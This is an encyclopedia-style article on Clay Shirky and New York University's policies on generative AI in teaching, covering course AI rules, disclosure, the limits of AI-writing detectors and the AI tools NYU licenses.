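# Clay Shirky and New York University's response to generative AI

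## Shirky's job and NYU's first response to ChatGPT

Clay Shirky (born 1964) is an American writer on the social and economic effects of the internet and the vice provost for AI and technology in education at New York University (NYU). NYU is a private university centered on Washington Square in New York City, with degree-granting campuses in Abu Dhabi and Shanghai. When generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code on request) came into wide use at the end of 2022, Shirky became responsible for helping NYU's teachers and students adapt. He works in the provost's office, the part of the central administration that oversees teaching and academic standards. The office has published advice on AI since January 2023. Much of it is unsigned, and the unsigned advice represents the office's position rather than Shirky's own words. NYU's schools and professors have made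 their own decisions, sometimes quite different ones.

Shirky is best known for *Here Comes Everybody* (2008), a book about how people use the internet to organize without formal organizations. He also wrote *Cognitive Surplus* (2010) and *Little Rice* (2015), the latter about the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi. He joined NYU's full-time faculty in 2004 and holds appointments in journalism and in the Interactive Telecommunications Program at the Tisch School of the Arts, according to *Clay Shirky*, his staff biography at NYU Shanghai. He served in the planning group for the Shanghai campus and was the campus's chief information officer from 2014 to 2017. He also taught interactive media arts there. He helped faculty adapt to teaching in China, according to an October 2025 report in Washington Square News, NYU's student newspaper.

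Back in New York, he was assistant provost for educational technology by October 2017 and later became vice provost for educational technologies. He still had that title on February 2, 2023, when the student newspaper published its first long report on NYU and ChatGPT. On October 27, NYU's *Conference Schedule* for an event on generative AI listed him as vice provost for AI and technology in education. AAC&U's *Clay Shirky*, a biography from an association of American colleges, uses the new title but describes his duties in exactly the same words as the older Shanghai biography. He develops technology-based teaching across the university, oversees its strategy for instructional technology, keeps an inventory of online courses, and helps schools use technology to recruit students, support them and save them money. Neither biography mentions any power over course rules or misconduct cases.

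### What the provost's office can impose

Under NYU's *Standards of Conduct*, the faculty of each college or school have the authority to set academic standards and handle allegations of academic misconduct. NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Student Code of Conduct*, for example, has its own procedures for academic misconduct, with penalties up to expulsion from the university. NYU Law's *disciplinary procedures* bind students to both the Law School's policies and the university's.

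NYU also has a university-wide academic integrity policy, but it leaves much of the detail to others. According to Washington Square News' *ChatGPT is here* (2023), the policy forbade students to submit work they had not created or to break the academic guidelines of their own schools and departments. It did not mention ChatGPT. The same use of the software could therefore be misconduct in one course and assigned homework in another. In NYU's *teaching with generative tools*, a guidance page for faculty, the provost's office acknowledges that there is no default rule on which uses are acceptable and that students cannot know without being told.

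So the office writes recommendations. It can draft sample wording for a syllabus, but professors are free to ignore it. Its memo *Adapting Writing Assignments to Generative AI* reminds instructors that the schools oversee academic integrity policy and advises them to check their own school's recommendations. Shirky also chairs a faculty committee on technology-enhanced education, which advises the provost's office on tools and policies for teaching, according to NYU's *Technology-Enhanced Education*. In 2023–24 the committee had more than twenty members, from fields including law and dentistry.

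Shirky had thought about NYU in these terms well before ChatGPT. NYU's *Clay Shirky Keynote* (2017) summarizes his October 2017 talk to the university's educational technology staff, in which he stressed that innovation happens in the schools and that a decentralized university needs more communication between the schools and the center.

In October 2024 a student columnist, Andreja Zivkovic, complained in Washington Square News (2024) of a "patchwork" of AI rules that varied from class to class and sometimes contradicted one another. She argued that the university had pushed the work of preventing cheating and teaching a new skill onto individual professors. Shirky replied in the comments. He wrote of his title that "whenever anything digital touches the classroom, my job is to help people adapt." He agreed that the place of AI at NYU was ambiguous, but said that there would never be much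 standardized policy. Computer science instructors had told his office that teaching with AI was essential because their graduates would have to use it at work, while screenwriting instructors had said that banning it was essential because the union their students hoped to join forbade its use by contract. He added that NYU offers some 600 kinds of degree and that the office's aim was "to aid faculty and student judgement about AI, not to replace it."

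Shirky defended the arrangement on its merits and did not say that he lacked the authority to issue a uniform rule, though the university's own policy suggests that he did. His example is a good argument against a single rule on whether students may use AI. It is a weaker answer to the rest of Zivkovic's complaint, that students rarely got clear instructions in any given class and had nowhere to learn how to use the tools properly. Shirky largely conceded this, writing that there was "still too much confusion and too little conversation in individual classes."

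In *I, chatbot*, an early 2026 essay for Yale's alumni magazine, Shirky described the common approach at Yale, NYU and most other universities as deferring "downward to the departments" and, within departments, to individual faculty.

### The first months

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it had a million users by December 5. Shirky has consistently attributed this speed to the interface. He wrote in the 2026 essay that earlier versions of the underlying model had been available for months with little uptake, and that the difference was that people could now simply talk to it. He had told the student newspaper in February 2023 that the revolutionary part was usability, not the technology.

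ChatGPT came out just before the end of NYU's fall term, and professors noticed almost at once. Jenni Quilter, who directed the university's Expository Writing Program, told the news site Vice that some students had used ChatGPT in December. A teaching assistant in computer science told Washington Square News that his course's instructor had run the fall final exam questions through ChatGPT to make sure it could not solve them.

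According to Shirky, these December cases led NYU to set up a working group of 50 faculty and staff, which he chaired, to guide instructors. On January 21, 2023, the provost's office sent the schools a provisional note that described three broad ways for faculty to respond and advised caution with software said to detect AI writing. The note did not set a university-wide policy.

Shirky described the following spring term as an experiment. The university would see how ChatGPT could be used in its classrooms, then use the results and comments from students and faculty to decide on guidance for the next semester. He expected the rules to keep changing for several years. The newspaper reported no comparison groups or measures of success, so by "experiment" he seems to have meant trying different classroom uses and collecting feedback, rather than running a controlled trial.

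Instructors' policies varied. David Levene, who chaired the Department of Classics, told Vice that his syllabus banned ChatGPT and that he would treat its use as plagiarism unless he had expressly permitted it for an assignment. He had also tried several essay prompts on the early 2023 version of ChatGPT and told his students that the best results deserved a B-minus and the worst a clear F. Under a Tisch syllabus, using AI tools to generate text or content counted as plagiarism. In a macroeconomics course, students could not communicate with anyone, "including ChatGPT," during the 24 hours a quiz was open, and the instructor had deliberately made the time limit tight.

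Other professors changed their assignments rather than their rules. One French course had students write all their essays in class. Dino Sossi, who taught a course on AI at the School of Professional Studies, let students use the tools but rewrote his prompts to ask for personal details that the software would not have. In one writing class, each student wrote a two-sentence synopsis of a film, asked ChatGPT for another and compared the two. The student who described the exercise said her professors did not want ChatGPT used to write the actual essays. But Robert Ausch, who taught a psychology course on cognition, changed nothing. His exams were closely tied to his lectures, and he did not think it was a professor's job to "catch" students.

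Some of the press reported this as a ban by the university. The Post Millennial's headline, *ChatGPT banned by New York University to prevent plagiarism*, is wrong, and so is the article's opening claim that NYU itself was updating its class syllabuses to prohibit the software. The article relies on Vice's report, which attributed the bans to professors, and uses the same three examples: Levene's course, the Tisch class and the macroeconomics quiz. Levene's rule allowed exceptions, and the macroeconomics rule, as quoted, covered a quiz. New York City's education department, which runs the city's public schools and has no connection with NYU's rules, did block ChatGPT on its networks and devices that January.

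Quilter said that both individual departments and the university had given instructors guidelines for handling unauthorized use of AI. The penalties she described were the usual ones for plagiarism, from redoing the assignment to a lower grade and a report to the dean of the student's college. The guidelines covered what to do when a student broke a professor's rule, but they did not ban AI, and at the start of February 2023 NYU had no universal policy on its use in the classroom.

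### Asking students and faculty

On October 26 and 27, 2023, the office held a virtual conference on teaching with generative AI, the first in a series organized by De Angela Duff, an associate vice provost who also teaches at the engineering school. Shirky opened the main day with a session on generative AI at NYU and later led another on academic integrity. Professors gave short talks on subjects including a virtual dental patient and writing assignments designed to deflect AI use. Four students took part in an unrecorded roundtable with a student moderator.

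A month later, on November 30, Shirky addressed students in a guest essay for Washington Square News. He wrote that they were adapting faster than the faculty or the administration, and that the university had few forums for hearing from them. He asked them to fill in a confidential form about which tools and techniques worked, what their instructors said about permitted use, and which assignments made good use of AI. He also invited them to confidential interviews. He wanted to learn how NYU as a whole should adapt, not to identify individual users, and he promised to share the results in aggregate.

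In the same essay he predicted that AI would transform higher education over "20 semesters, not two." In his October 2024 reply to Zivkovic he said forty semesters, not four, doubling the wait from about ten years to about twenty. He gave no calculation for either figure, and both are probably best read as meaning that the change would be slow.

It is unclear whether the promised results ever appeared. Neither NYU's history of its AI symposia nor Shirky's later accounts of what students had told him give figures from the form. In *Is AI Enhancing Education or Replacing It?* (2025), he drew on two years of conversations with professors and students, and on remarks a colleague had collected from students who felt "deeply conflicted" about their use of AI. These anecdotes don't show how common such feelings were.

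The symposia left a better public record. NYU's *Teaching & Learning with Generative AI Symposium Series* lists four more after the first:

- February 2024: practical guidance, including talks on drafting course policies and on keeping AI out of graded writing
- October 2024: student perspectives
- February 2025: "postplagiarism," Sarah Eaton's term for academic integrity once AI tools are everywhere
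- October 2025: uses of NotebookLM, a Google AI tool for working with documents

NYU credits the series with connecting thousands of educators, students and administrators. It offers no evidence on whether their teaching changed.

The October 2024 event comes closest to a published result of the consultation. Duff's *Recap of Teaching and Learning with Generative AI* reports that students on the opening panel wanted faculty to acknowledge AI in the classroom because, as one put it, "It is no longer a secret." They asked for more guidance and did not think outright bans were the solution. In a later session, students said professors should state their policies clearly and make it safe to discuss them. These students had agreed to speak at a university event about AI, and several were there to present their own uses of it, so they may well have been keener on the tools than most students.

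Evgeniya Efremova, who directed the teaching center at NYU Shanghai, gave a more systematic talk at the same symposium, based on 20 interviews with students there. She described three patterns of use: AI as a tutor and learning partner, as a means of survival, and as an efficient shortcut through academic work. A student's pattern depended on both goals and skills, and the use did not always support learning. Twenty interviews on one campus are enough to identify these patterns, but not to estimate how many NYU students follow each.

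Faculty could also join a monthly meeting of the provost's Teaching and Generative Tools Working Group, according to *Teaching with Generative AI*, a later NYU resource page. Shirky and Duff gathered student feedback across NYU's campuses through a student council.

In October 2025, Washington Square News asked Shirky what this feedback had taught him, and he answered that "students don't trust us." He said students were only moderately willing to tell professors that they had used AI, even though the university had been asking them to. One reason he gave was that students feared trouble if a professor disliked how they had used a tool, even when the university had promised there would be none. The other was that students knew they would learn less by taking shortcuts, but were short of time and anxious about their grades. He gave no numbers, and this is an administrator's summary of what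 he had heard. If he is right, students who hide their AI use from professors may also hide it from the provost's office, which would make the consultation less reliable.

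## How NYU advises faculty to set AI rules for their courses

The provost's office asks every instructor to write a course AI policy stating how students may use AI in a course or assignment. Its main guide to writing one is the unsigned, undated memo *Adapting Writing Assignments to Generative AI*. NYU's Arts & Science technology office linked to the memo in *Worried about ChatGPT?*, a post advertising workshops on August 24 and 29. The post doesn't give a year, but its opening remark that hardly any instructor can still be unaware of ChatGPT fits the summer of 2023.

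The office had offered three options in its provisional note of January 21, 2023. As Washington Square News summarized them, instructors could look for AI use in completed work, design assignments that were hard to complete with AI, or allow AI with restrictions. The office warned writing teachers that good prose no longer proved that a student had done the work. In the memo, the office no longer lists checking finished work among its main strategies, though it still gives a procedure for suspected misuse. It suggests instead that instructors advise students against AI before they start. That was probably the more realistic choice, since the office warns that most evidence of AI use is circumstantial.

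### One history essay under three strategies

Suppose a history instructor assigns 1,500 words on the causes of the New York City draft riots of July 1863. The class has read newspaper reports from that week and a chapter by a historian.

An instructor who advises against AI can keep the essay question as it is. The instructor explains that students learn to weigh one cause against another by doing it themselves, and puts a statement in the syllabus. In the sample statement from NYU's memo, the instructor says that "writing is a form of thinking," asks students not to use AI as "a shortcut or substitute for drafting and editing," and adds that taking credit for writing they did not create violates the academic integrity policy. This approach lets the instructor keep some of the existing course design, but the office acknowledges that instructors can recommend against these tools and cannot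 prevent their use. Students have to police themselves, so the office suggests citing the school's honor code or, if the school has none, considering one for the class.

The office tells instructors to be specific about dos and don'ts, but the sample wording is too vague. A student who asks ChatGPT for five possible causes of the riots and then writes the essay herself has not used it for drafting or editing. She and her instructor could reasonably disagree about whether she followed the rule.

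An instructor who wants to avoid AI changes the assignment so that AI is of little use. Students might first write about the riots in class, so the instructor can see how they write unaided. They then hand in a rough draft, use passages the class has discussed, and present their argument aloud. Under the sample statement, they may brainstorm with AI but must produce the assignment themselves. The statement also warns that AI tools do these tasks badly and that weak work will lose marks "regardless of how it was created." A student who pastes in a generic account of the riots would get a low grade for ignoring the class material, and the instructor would not have to prove who wrote it. The advantage the memo gives is that such assignments require student effort. The office concedes that they are "a moving target" and need regular review, because AI may be able to do next semester what it cannot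 do now.

The instructor could integrate AI by having students debate ChatGPT, which would defend a rival explanation of the riots. Students would check its claims against the readings and then write their own conclusion. This adapts the "Socratic opponent," one of eleven roles for AI in a table that the office based on a UNESCO list. The sample statement limits students to the uses noted in each assignment and requires "effort you learn from." With each essay, students also hand in a description of which tools and prompts they used, for which parts of the work, and what they think they learned. The office expects this approach to encourage open discussion of AI in class. However, it makes the assignment less predictable and creates extra work for the instructor, who has to understand what each student did.

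Instructors may choose a strategy for a whole course or for one assignment. The office notes that advising against AI combines well with assignments designed to avoid it. It recommends that all instructors try ChatGPT or a similar tool at least once before revising a syllabus.

By October 2024, the first strategy had a blunter name, "forbidding." Zivkovic's column in Washington Square News listed the university's three suggestions as integrating, avoiding or forbidding AI. NYU Wagner, the university's graduate school of public service, described the provost's guide in the same terms on a resource page updated in 2026. Students are less likely to mistake "forbidding" for a suggestion, but the new wording doesn't help instructors stop them from using AI at home.

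### From taking credit to making an effort

In its memo, the office also recommends three principles for students that apply under any strategy. Students should acknowledge their use of AI. They should understand that taking credit for writing they did not create violates university policy and academic norms. They are also responsible for any errors in the writing they submit, even if software generated it.

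The office later revised this list on its guidance page about teaching with generative tools. The page was probably online by October 2024, when Zivkovic quoted wording that also appears there about the lack of an "obvious line" between acceptable and unacceptable use. The office kept the duty to acknowledge AI, but changed responsibility for errors to responsibility for the content and accuracy of any work, however the student created it. It replaced the principle about taking credit with a statement that students learn only from productive effort and should understand how misuse or overuse of AI threatens it.

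The new principle covers a case that the old one missed. A student who hands in an AI-written essay on the draft riots, and says that AI wrote it, has not taken false credit but has not learned much about writing history either. The old wording also applied only to writing, while the later page covers images and code as well. Either gap could explain the change, but the office gave no reason for it. The memo's sample statement for courses that integrate AI already included effort, and the revision extended it to every course.

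This principle is difficult to enforce, though. An instructor can ask a student whether she used ChatGPT and compare her answer with her drafts, but has no similar test for whether her effort was productive. The principle is more useful for explaining a rule to students than for deciding a misconduct case, and the university's integrity policy still forbids students to submit work they did not create. For the long term, the office proposes giving more assessments that each count for less, with quick feedback, so that students can make progress in small steps. On the same page, it tells faculty who believe their students are not using AI that they are wrong.

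NYU's schools have turned this advice into syllabus language in different ways. NYU's guidance for Arts & Science instructors (2024) calls for a statement on AI in the syllabus "at a minimum." NYU Steinhardt's *Academic Integrity and Syllabus Support in the Age of Generative AI* offers instructors a chatbot that drafts statements from details of their course. A department handbook at NYU has sample statements ranging from a complete ban on AI to welcoming its use with attribution. One requires a written request before each use. Another, from an NYU course, says that AI-created material should not exceed 25% of the work. It is hard to see how anyone would measure that share if AI had suggested an essay's outline and reworded half its sentences.

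### Would a default rule work?

Zivkovic wanted the university itself to give clear direction on AI. She exaggerated in saying that students had no resources outside the classroom. *Student Learning with Generative AI*, an NYU guide that students had adapted from University of Sydney principles, was available by July 2024. It advises students to save their drafts, check facts and keep their own style. But its first instruction is to follow each instructor's guidance, which doesn't help students whose instructors have given none.

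Shirky said that computer science and screenwriting have opposite demands, which he called "competing commitments." He added that preferences also varied among faculty in the same department and among assignments in the same course.

There is good evidence that AI rules need to vary between courses and fields. Guidance from about 2025 for the Integrated Design & Media department at NYU Tandon states that neither the university, the school nor the department has an explicit policy on these tools. To show why instructors should decide, it explains that a graduate theory class in the department might ban AI, while an undergraduate class on creative uses of the image generator Midjourney could not. *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (Grove, 2026) describes an analysis of 31,692 syllabi from a large public university in Texas by Igor Chirikov, an education researcher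 at the University of California, Berkeley. He found that the highly restrictive policies of the period after ChatGPT's release had eased in every discipline except the arts and humanities. His data come from one university, but they fit Shirky's account of fields moving in different directions.

Such variety is an argument against a single binding rule, but not against a default rule that applies only when an instructor has not written a different one. Columbia Law School adopted such a policy on August 1, 2026. By default, its students may use AI to study, do research, test their arguments and improve their phrasing. They may not use it in examinations or during class, or to do the legal analysis that an assignment is meant to assess. Editing AI-generated text does not by itself make it the student's own work. Students must disclose any use that contributes to what they submit. Instructors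 can replace these rules for a course or a single assignment if they do so in writing, at least in the initial syllabus, and give students advance notice.

Under a similar system at NYU, the computer science instructor could require AI and the screenwriting instructor could ban it, each with a few lines in the syllabus. The default would matter in courses where the instructor had written nothing, which is where students now have to guess what is allowed. Shirky's example therefore doesn't rebut this version of the proposal.

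A default would have drawbacks, however. Columbia's applies only to its law school, which trains students for one profession, and it supplements the university's broader *Generative AI Policy*. A default for NYU's 600 kinds of degree would probably be either too general to settle much or wrong for many courses. Even a detailed default requires judgment. Columbia's law students may ask AI for alternative phrasing but must submit "student-composed" work, and many paragraphs will be hard to classify. Some instructors might also rely on the default and never discuss AI with their classes, though Shirky wants more discussion.

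Defaults set by each school seem a better fit for NYU, where the schools already oversee academic integrity policy. Wagner has gone part of the way by asking its faculty to choose one of three standard syllabus options. Shirky argued in his reply that NYU as a whole would never converge on one approach, but a law school or a film school can set its own default without university-wide agreement.

Leaving AI policy to the people closest to teaching can also fail politically. In April 2026 the regents of the Universities of Wisconsin, a system with 165,000 students, fired its president, Jay Rothman. Newsday (2026) reported that board leaders told state lawmakers he had been slow to address issues such as AI and had feared upsetting policymakers, faculty and staff. Under Rothman, the system had presented the regents with a systemwide AI framework that included instructional standards and academic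 integrity, but it evidently did not satisfy them.

Nell Gluckman covered the dispute for The Chronicle of Higher Education. Elon University's *Lee Rainie discusses AI leadership challenges in higher education* gives the article's title as *How Chaos Surrounding AI Can Sink a College Presidency*. Yisu (2026) summarized the article that July in *AI × LEARNING*, a weekly digest at Duke Kunshan University. Rothman's defense was close to Shirky's position at NYU. Rothman believed a systemwide policy would not help because each university was keeping up with events on its own. One regent complained to state senators that the board had no "guidelines or guardrails on AI."

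In the article, Yisu quotes Shirky's advice to convene "a broad, complicated conversation that has no easy answers." This is consistent with what he told Zivkovic in 2024 and with what NYU had done through its working group and symposia. Yisu concludes from Wisconsin that people now see the lack of a visible process as a failure of leadership, and NYU does fairly well by that standard. But a conversation would not have satisfied a regent who wanted guardrails, or a student with an essay due and no instructions. Yisu quotes only a fragment, and Shirky may have had more to say about rules. Rothman's firing is weak evidence for a systemwide policy, since the regents had other complaints about him.

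### Disclosure and expiring assignments

The first principle on both of the office's lists is disclosure, in which students state whether and how they used AI in a piece of work. This is also the weakest part of the advice. Shirky told Washington Square News in October 2025 that students were only moderately willing to disclose, partly because they did not trust promises that they would stay out of trouble.

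Students have reason to doubt that they can safely disclose how they used AI. Instructors give the grades and the schools handle misconduct, so a promise of leniency from the provost's office depends on their willingness to honor it. None of the memo's three sample statements includes such a promise. Suppose a student in the history course debates ChatGPT as assigned and then has it rewrite two paragraphs. If she reports the rewriting, she admits to misconduct. If she leaves it out, her instructor will probably have only circumstantial evidence against her. The office suggests that an instructor might let a student who admits misuse redo the work, if the school's policy permits it, but a student deciding what to disclose cannot count on that.

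Columbia Law School has not solved this problem either. It describes disclosure as educational and hopes for a culture of openness, but it also warns students that disclosure will not excuse work that materially misrepresents their own effort.

Shirky told the newspaper that the difficulty arises because teachers are "both coaches and referees," who assign the work and also grade it. The more students see them as referees, the harder it is to talk honestly about AI. He called this a cultural problem more than a policy one. That seems only partly right, since an instructor could, with the school's agreement, write into the syllabus that a student who discloses a forbidden use will have to redo the work but will not face a charge. This would not make students trust their teachers immediately, but it would give them something firmer than an administrator's assurance. The Tandon department reports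 that students have repeatedly said they will follow their instructors' guidance on AI. Both accounts could be true, since a student may be willing to follow a rule but not to admit breaking it.

Assignments designed to avoid AI go out of date, as the office predicted. The memo recommends asking for quotations from course material and tying essays to specific readings. Yet Wagner's resource page now tells faculty that they and their students can safely upload course work to Gemini and NotebookLM, two Google tools that NYU provides. A student who has uploaded the 1863 newspapers can find a suitable quotation with little difficulty. By August 2026 Columbia Law School was describing AI as able to complete complex tasks with "previously unthinkable speed and accuracy."

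Requirements that depend on the student's presence, such as writing in class or answering questions about a finished essay, should remain effective longer. NYU SPS, the university's School of Professional Studies, reports that Duff recommended oral defenses, traditional written exams, and portfolios that document how students did their work at a later workshop. By then Shirky had lost confidence in redesign as a general solution. In a New York Times essay quoted in Levere's *LEVR’s thoughts NY Times article*, he wrote "We've tried" about changing assignments, and said that this could not by itself prevent students from using AI to avoid the work.

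## Why NYU rejects AI detectors and supplies AI chatbots

A university might use AI detectors, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text, to catch students who ignore their instructors' advice and use AI to complete even redesigned assignments. NYU's provost's office has been wary of detectors from the start, largely because of false positives, where human writing is labeled as AI-written, and its position has hardened since 2023. Meanwhile, NYU has licensed a growing set of AI tools for its students and staff.

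In January 2023 the office only advised caution with detectors, which it said were sometimes inaccurate. Washington Square News reported that OpenAI had called its own detection tool imperfect. In the later memo on writing assignments, NYU told instructors who planned to use a detector to inform students at the start of the class and never to accuse a student "based solely or mainly on the output of these detectors." Instructors could still use a detector's result as supporting evidence. On its guidance page about teaching with generative tools, the office left out the instructions for using detectors and wrote that NYU "does not license or endorse use of any of these tools."

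NYU's schools give similar advice. An NYU Steinhardt notice that was online in May 2026 tells educators and students not to rely on detectors. Stern, NYU's business school, tells instructors that the provost's office and the university's educational technologists "largely recommend" against relying on them. None of this advice bans detectors, and an instructor could still try a free one.

Some outside summaries get the policy wrong. *New York University (NYU) AI Policy*, which the software vendor Trinka updated in February 2026, says NYU uses "Turnitin or similar tools" to identify AI-generated work. Further down, though, Trinka acknowledges that the NYU text it consulted does not define any detection tools. The confusion may arise because NYU licenses Turnitin as a plagiarism checker. NYU's *Update on Turnitin* explains that the software compares a submission with earlier papers and reports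 the percentage of matching text.

In a misconduct case, an instructor can put a copied paragraph next to its source, and the student can see the match. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that an AI detector offers only a prediction and a score, which nobody can check against a source.

Privacy is another obstacle. The US Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) limits how universities may share student records. Steinhardt warns that sharing data that identifies students with tools NYU has not licensed "will never be FERPA-compliant." On that reading, an instructor who uploads an essay with the student's name on it to an unlicensed detector violates FERPA even if the detector is right. Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) raised a similar concern about giving student data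 to outside companies with unknown privacy policies.

### What instructors should do instead

An instructor who suspects misuse should first document the reasons. The office's memo suggests looking for perfect grammar, a bland style, sudden changes in tone, vague claims, false references, and lists in place of developed ideas. Instructors can also compare the essay with the student's earlier work, especially in-class work, and check for drafts or signs of editing.

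The instructor should then use the evidence to ask the student about inappropriate or unacknowledged AI use. If the student admits it and the school's policy allows, the instructor may ask for a rewrite with evidence of editing. If the student denies it and the instructor is still suspicious, they should involve the school's administration.

This procedure gives the student specific reasons to answer, which a detector score does not. But several of the signs are weak evidence. A student with perfect grammar may have had help from a tutor, and one whose style changes halfway through may have written the essay over two weeks. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* cites anecdotal evidence that people, as well as detectors, may mistake autistic writing for AI.

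A reference to a nonexistent work is much better evidence of AI use, though it may become less useful. NotebookLM, one of the tools NYU supplies, cites uploaded documents when answering questions about them.

The office acknowledges that these cases depend on an instructor's judgment, but doesn't estimate how often instructors are wrong. Instructors also produce false positives, and their rate could be higher than a good detector's.

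### Why a small error rate can matter

These numbers are illustrative and do not describe NYU. Suppose 1,000 students each submit an essay, and AI wrote 100 of them. A detector catches 80% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900. It flags 80 AI-written essays and 45 human-written ones, so 45 of the 125 flagged students, or 36%, are innocent. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of the human-written essays, 9 of the 89 flagged students, or about 10%, would be innocent. It misses 20 AI-written essays in both cases.

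The result depends heavily on how common AI writing is. If AI wrote 500 of the essays, the detector with the 5% error rate would flag 400 AI essays and 25 human ones, and only about 6% of the flagged students would be innocent. The office tells faculty that student AI use is widespread, so the first calculation may make detectors look worse than they would be in some courses. Still, 25 students would be suspected of using AI on essays they wrote themselves.

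The risk of a false flag also grows with each essay a student writes. Someone who writes ten without AI has roughly a 10% chance of at least one false flag at a 1% error rate, and a 40% chance at 5%, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that misreads a student's style once is likely to do so again, which would concentrate the false accusations on fewer people.

### What tests of detectors have found

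*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known evidence of this problem. It tested seven detectors on human-written essays. The detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders but misclassified as AI-generated more than half of the essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers.

In *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), Liang reports results from seven detectors on 88 American essays and 91 TOEFL essays. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91, and all seven flagged 18. Those 18 had lower perplexity, meaning a language model could predict their wording more easily. People writing in a second language often have a smaller vocabulary, so their prose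 may look predictable even when they haven't used AI.

This was good reason for caution in 2023, but it is weak evidence about detectors now. The sample was small, the TOEFL essays came from one Chinese educational forum, and the two groups differed in more than their first language. Turnitin, which sells a detector, later reported that its product showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its suggested minimum of 300 words.

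In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English writers with versions edited by native speakers, so the author and content stayed the same. False-positive rates across 13 detectors ranged from 0% to 100%, and the same edits raised the AI scores of some detectors and lowered those of others. The manuscripts came from a professional editing service, so the results may not carry over to undergraduate essays. One of the three researchers also works at Wordvice, an editing company. Still, the results show that an instructor learns little from hearing that a detector flagged a text without knowing which detector it was.

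The best detectors now make far fewer errors than NYU's warning about "high error rates" suggests. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) examined which detectors could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. Only Pangram, a commercial detector, could. In the example above, a false positive rate of 0.5% would mean four or five innocent students were flagged, about 5% of all those flagged. The researchers tested three commercial detectors and one open-source model on about 2,000 human passages and AI imitations of them, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where both work. The passages came from blogs, consumer reviews, news articles, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés, but included no student essays.

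*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) fills part of that gap by testing Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, on admissions essays submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI." Also counting the label "mixed," for text that is supposedly part human and part AI, raised the false positive rates. For GPTZero, counting mixed labels and accepting less confident verdicts raised the rate about tenfold. The rates were also higher per applicant than per essay, since applicants submit several essays.

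These findings undercut the office's prediction that detectors would become steadily less effective as AI improved, and weaken the case for refusing to consider any detector. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native writers, and recommends training and responsible use rather than bans. It also calls for institutions to agree on how to use detectors instead of leaving the decision to individual instructors. NYU has neither banned detectors nor approved one, so instructors who want to use one have to choose it on their own.

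The rule against relying mainly on a detector is still sound, and would be even if detectors became more accurate, because a detector can't tell which course's AI policy applies. One NYU instructor may allow rewording that another forbids. The question of which policy applies comes up most often with mixed writing, where the admissions study also found detectors less reliable.

Other universities differ on AI detection. University at Buffalo's *AI use in the classroom* confirms that Buffalo uses Turnitin's AI detection, although, like NYU, it lets instructors decide whether students may use AI. Syracuse University's *Detecting AI Created Content* says its technology office does not license, support or recommend any AI detector. NYU could reasonably license one well-tested detector and allow its results only as a reason to talk to a student. In-person assessment, which Shirky came to favor,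 would make detection largely unnecessary.

### The tools NYU supplies

Washington Square News listed NYU's main AI services in October 2025 as Google Gemini, NotebookLM, Microsoft Copilot, Zoom AI Companion and Adobe Firefly. Access varies, as NYU's list of AI services showed in April 2026:

| Service | Main use | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | General chatbot | All students, faculty and staff |
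| Google NotebookLM | Questions and study guides based on uploaded sources | All students, faculty and staff |
| Microsoft Copilot | AI features in Microsoft applications | Users of Microsoft applications, including NYU Microsoft 365 |
| Zoom AI Companion | Meeting summaries | Users of NYU Zoom |
| Adobe's AI features | Images, video and graphic design | Depends on a person's role at NYU |
| NYU Private GenAI Service | Secure access to AI models | Researchers whose projects need more than the Google tools |

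Everyone at NYU had access to Gemini and NotebookLM by June 2025, according to NYU's *New! Summer Faculty Learning Opportunities on Gen AI & Teaching*. Panayotis Mavromatis, who teaches music theory at Steinhardt, had already used NotebookLM in a graduate seminar that spring to help students through long weekly readings.

*Artificial Intelligence at GPH*, from NYU's School of Global Public Health, says that when people log in with an NYU account, Google does not train its models on their uploads or questions, and no person reviews them. Google saves past questions and answers, but only the user can see them, and the user may delete them. NYU Wagner, however, tells its faculty that the tools neither log questions nor save answers. The public health school's account is more plausible, since users could not look up their past questions if Google had not saved them.

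NYU's schools also disagree about the legal terms. The public health school places both tools under Google's general terms of service. Neowin's *Google brings Gemini to all Workspace for Education subscribers* reports that Google covers Gemini under its education terms, which promise stronger protections. NYU Stern's *What is Generative AI* also tells instructors that the privacy and security agreements for NYU's other Google services apply to Gemini. Steinhardt, however, warns that sharing student identifiers with Gemini would violate FERPA. Its warning probably predates the license, but an instructor who wants to upload student work could easily get the wrong answer.

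Some instructors want to upload student work to AI tools. At an October 2025 symposium on NotebookLM run by the provost's office, Adam Poltrack, an instructional designer at NYU's nursing college, proposed uploading all the student submissions and instructor feedback for an assignment so that NotebookLM could identify common mistakes. This would be hard to defend on a personal chatbot account, because FERPA covers student records of this kind. NYU's program for the event also included a Steinhardt student who used NotebookLM to draft a literature review proposal that he could refine.

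### Equal access and the Google contract

Shirky gave Washington Square News two reasons for supplying AI, one of which was fairness. Before NYU had its own tools, he said, "rich kids had better AI than poor kids," because a student with $20 a month could buy a much better service than the free one. NYU wanted a standard set of tools for everyone.

This argument is strongest in courses that require AI. An instructor who asks a class to debate a chatbot can't fairly expect some students to pay for a good one, and Stern recommends Gemini for coursework partly for this reason. NYU's licenses only set a minimum, though, and students with money can still buy something better.

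His other reason was student privacy. For a long time, he said, no company would write NYU a contract that complied with FERPA. AI companies became interested when they realized universities were a major source of new users, and Google "ended up being the only one" willing to sign.

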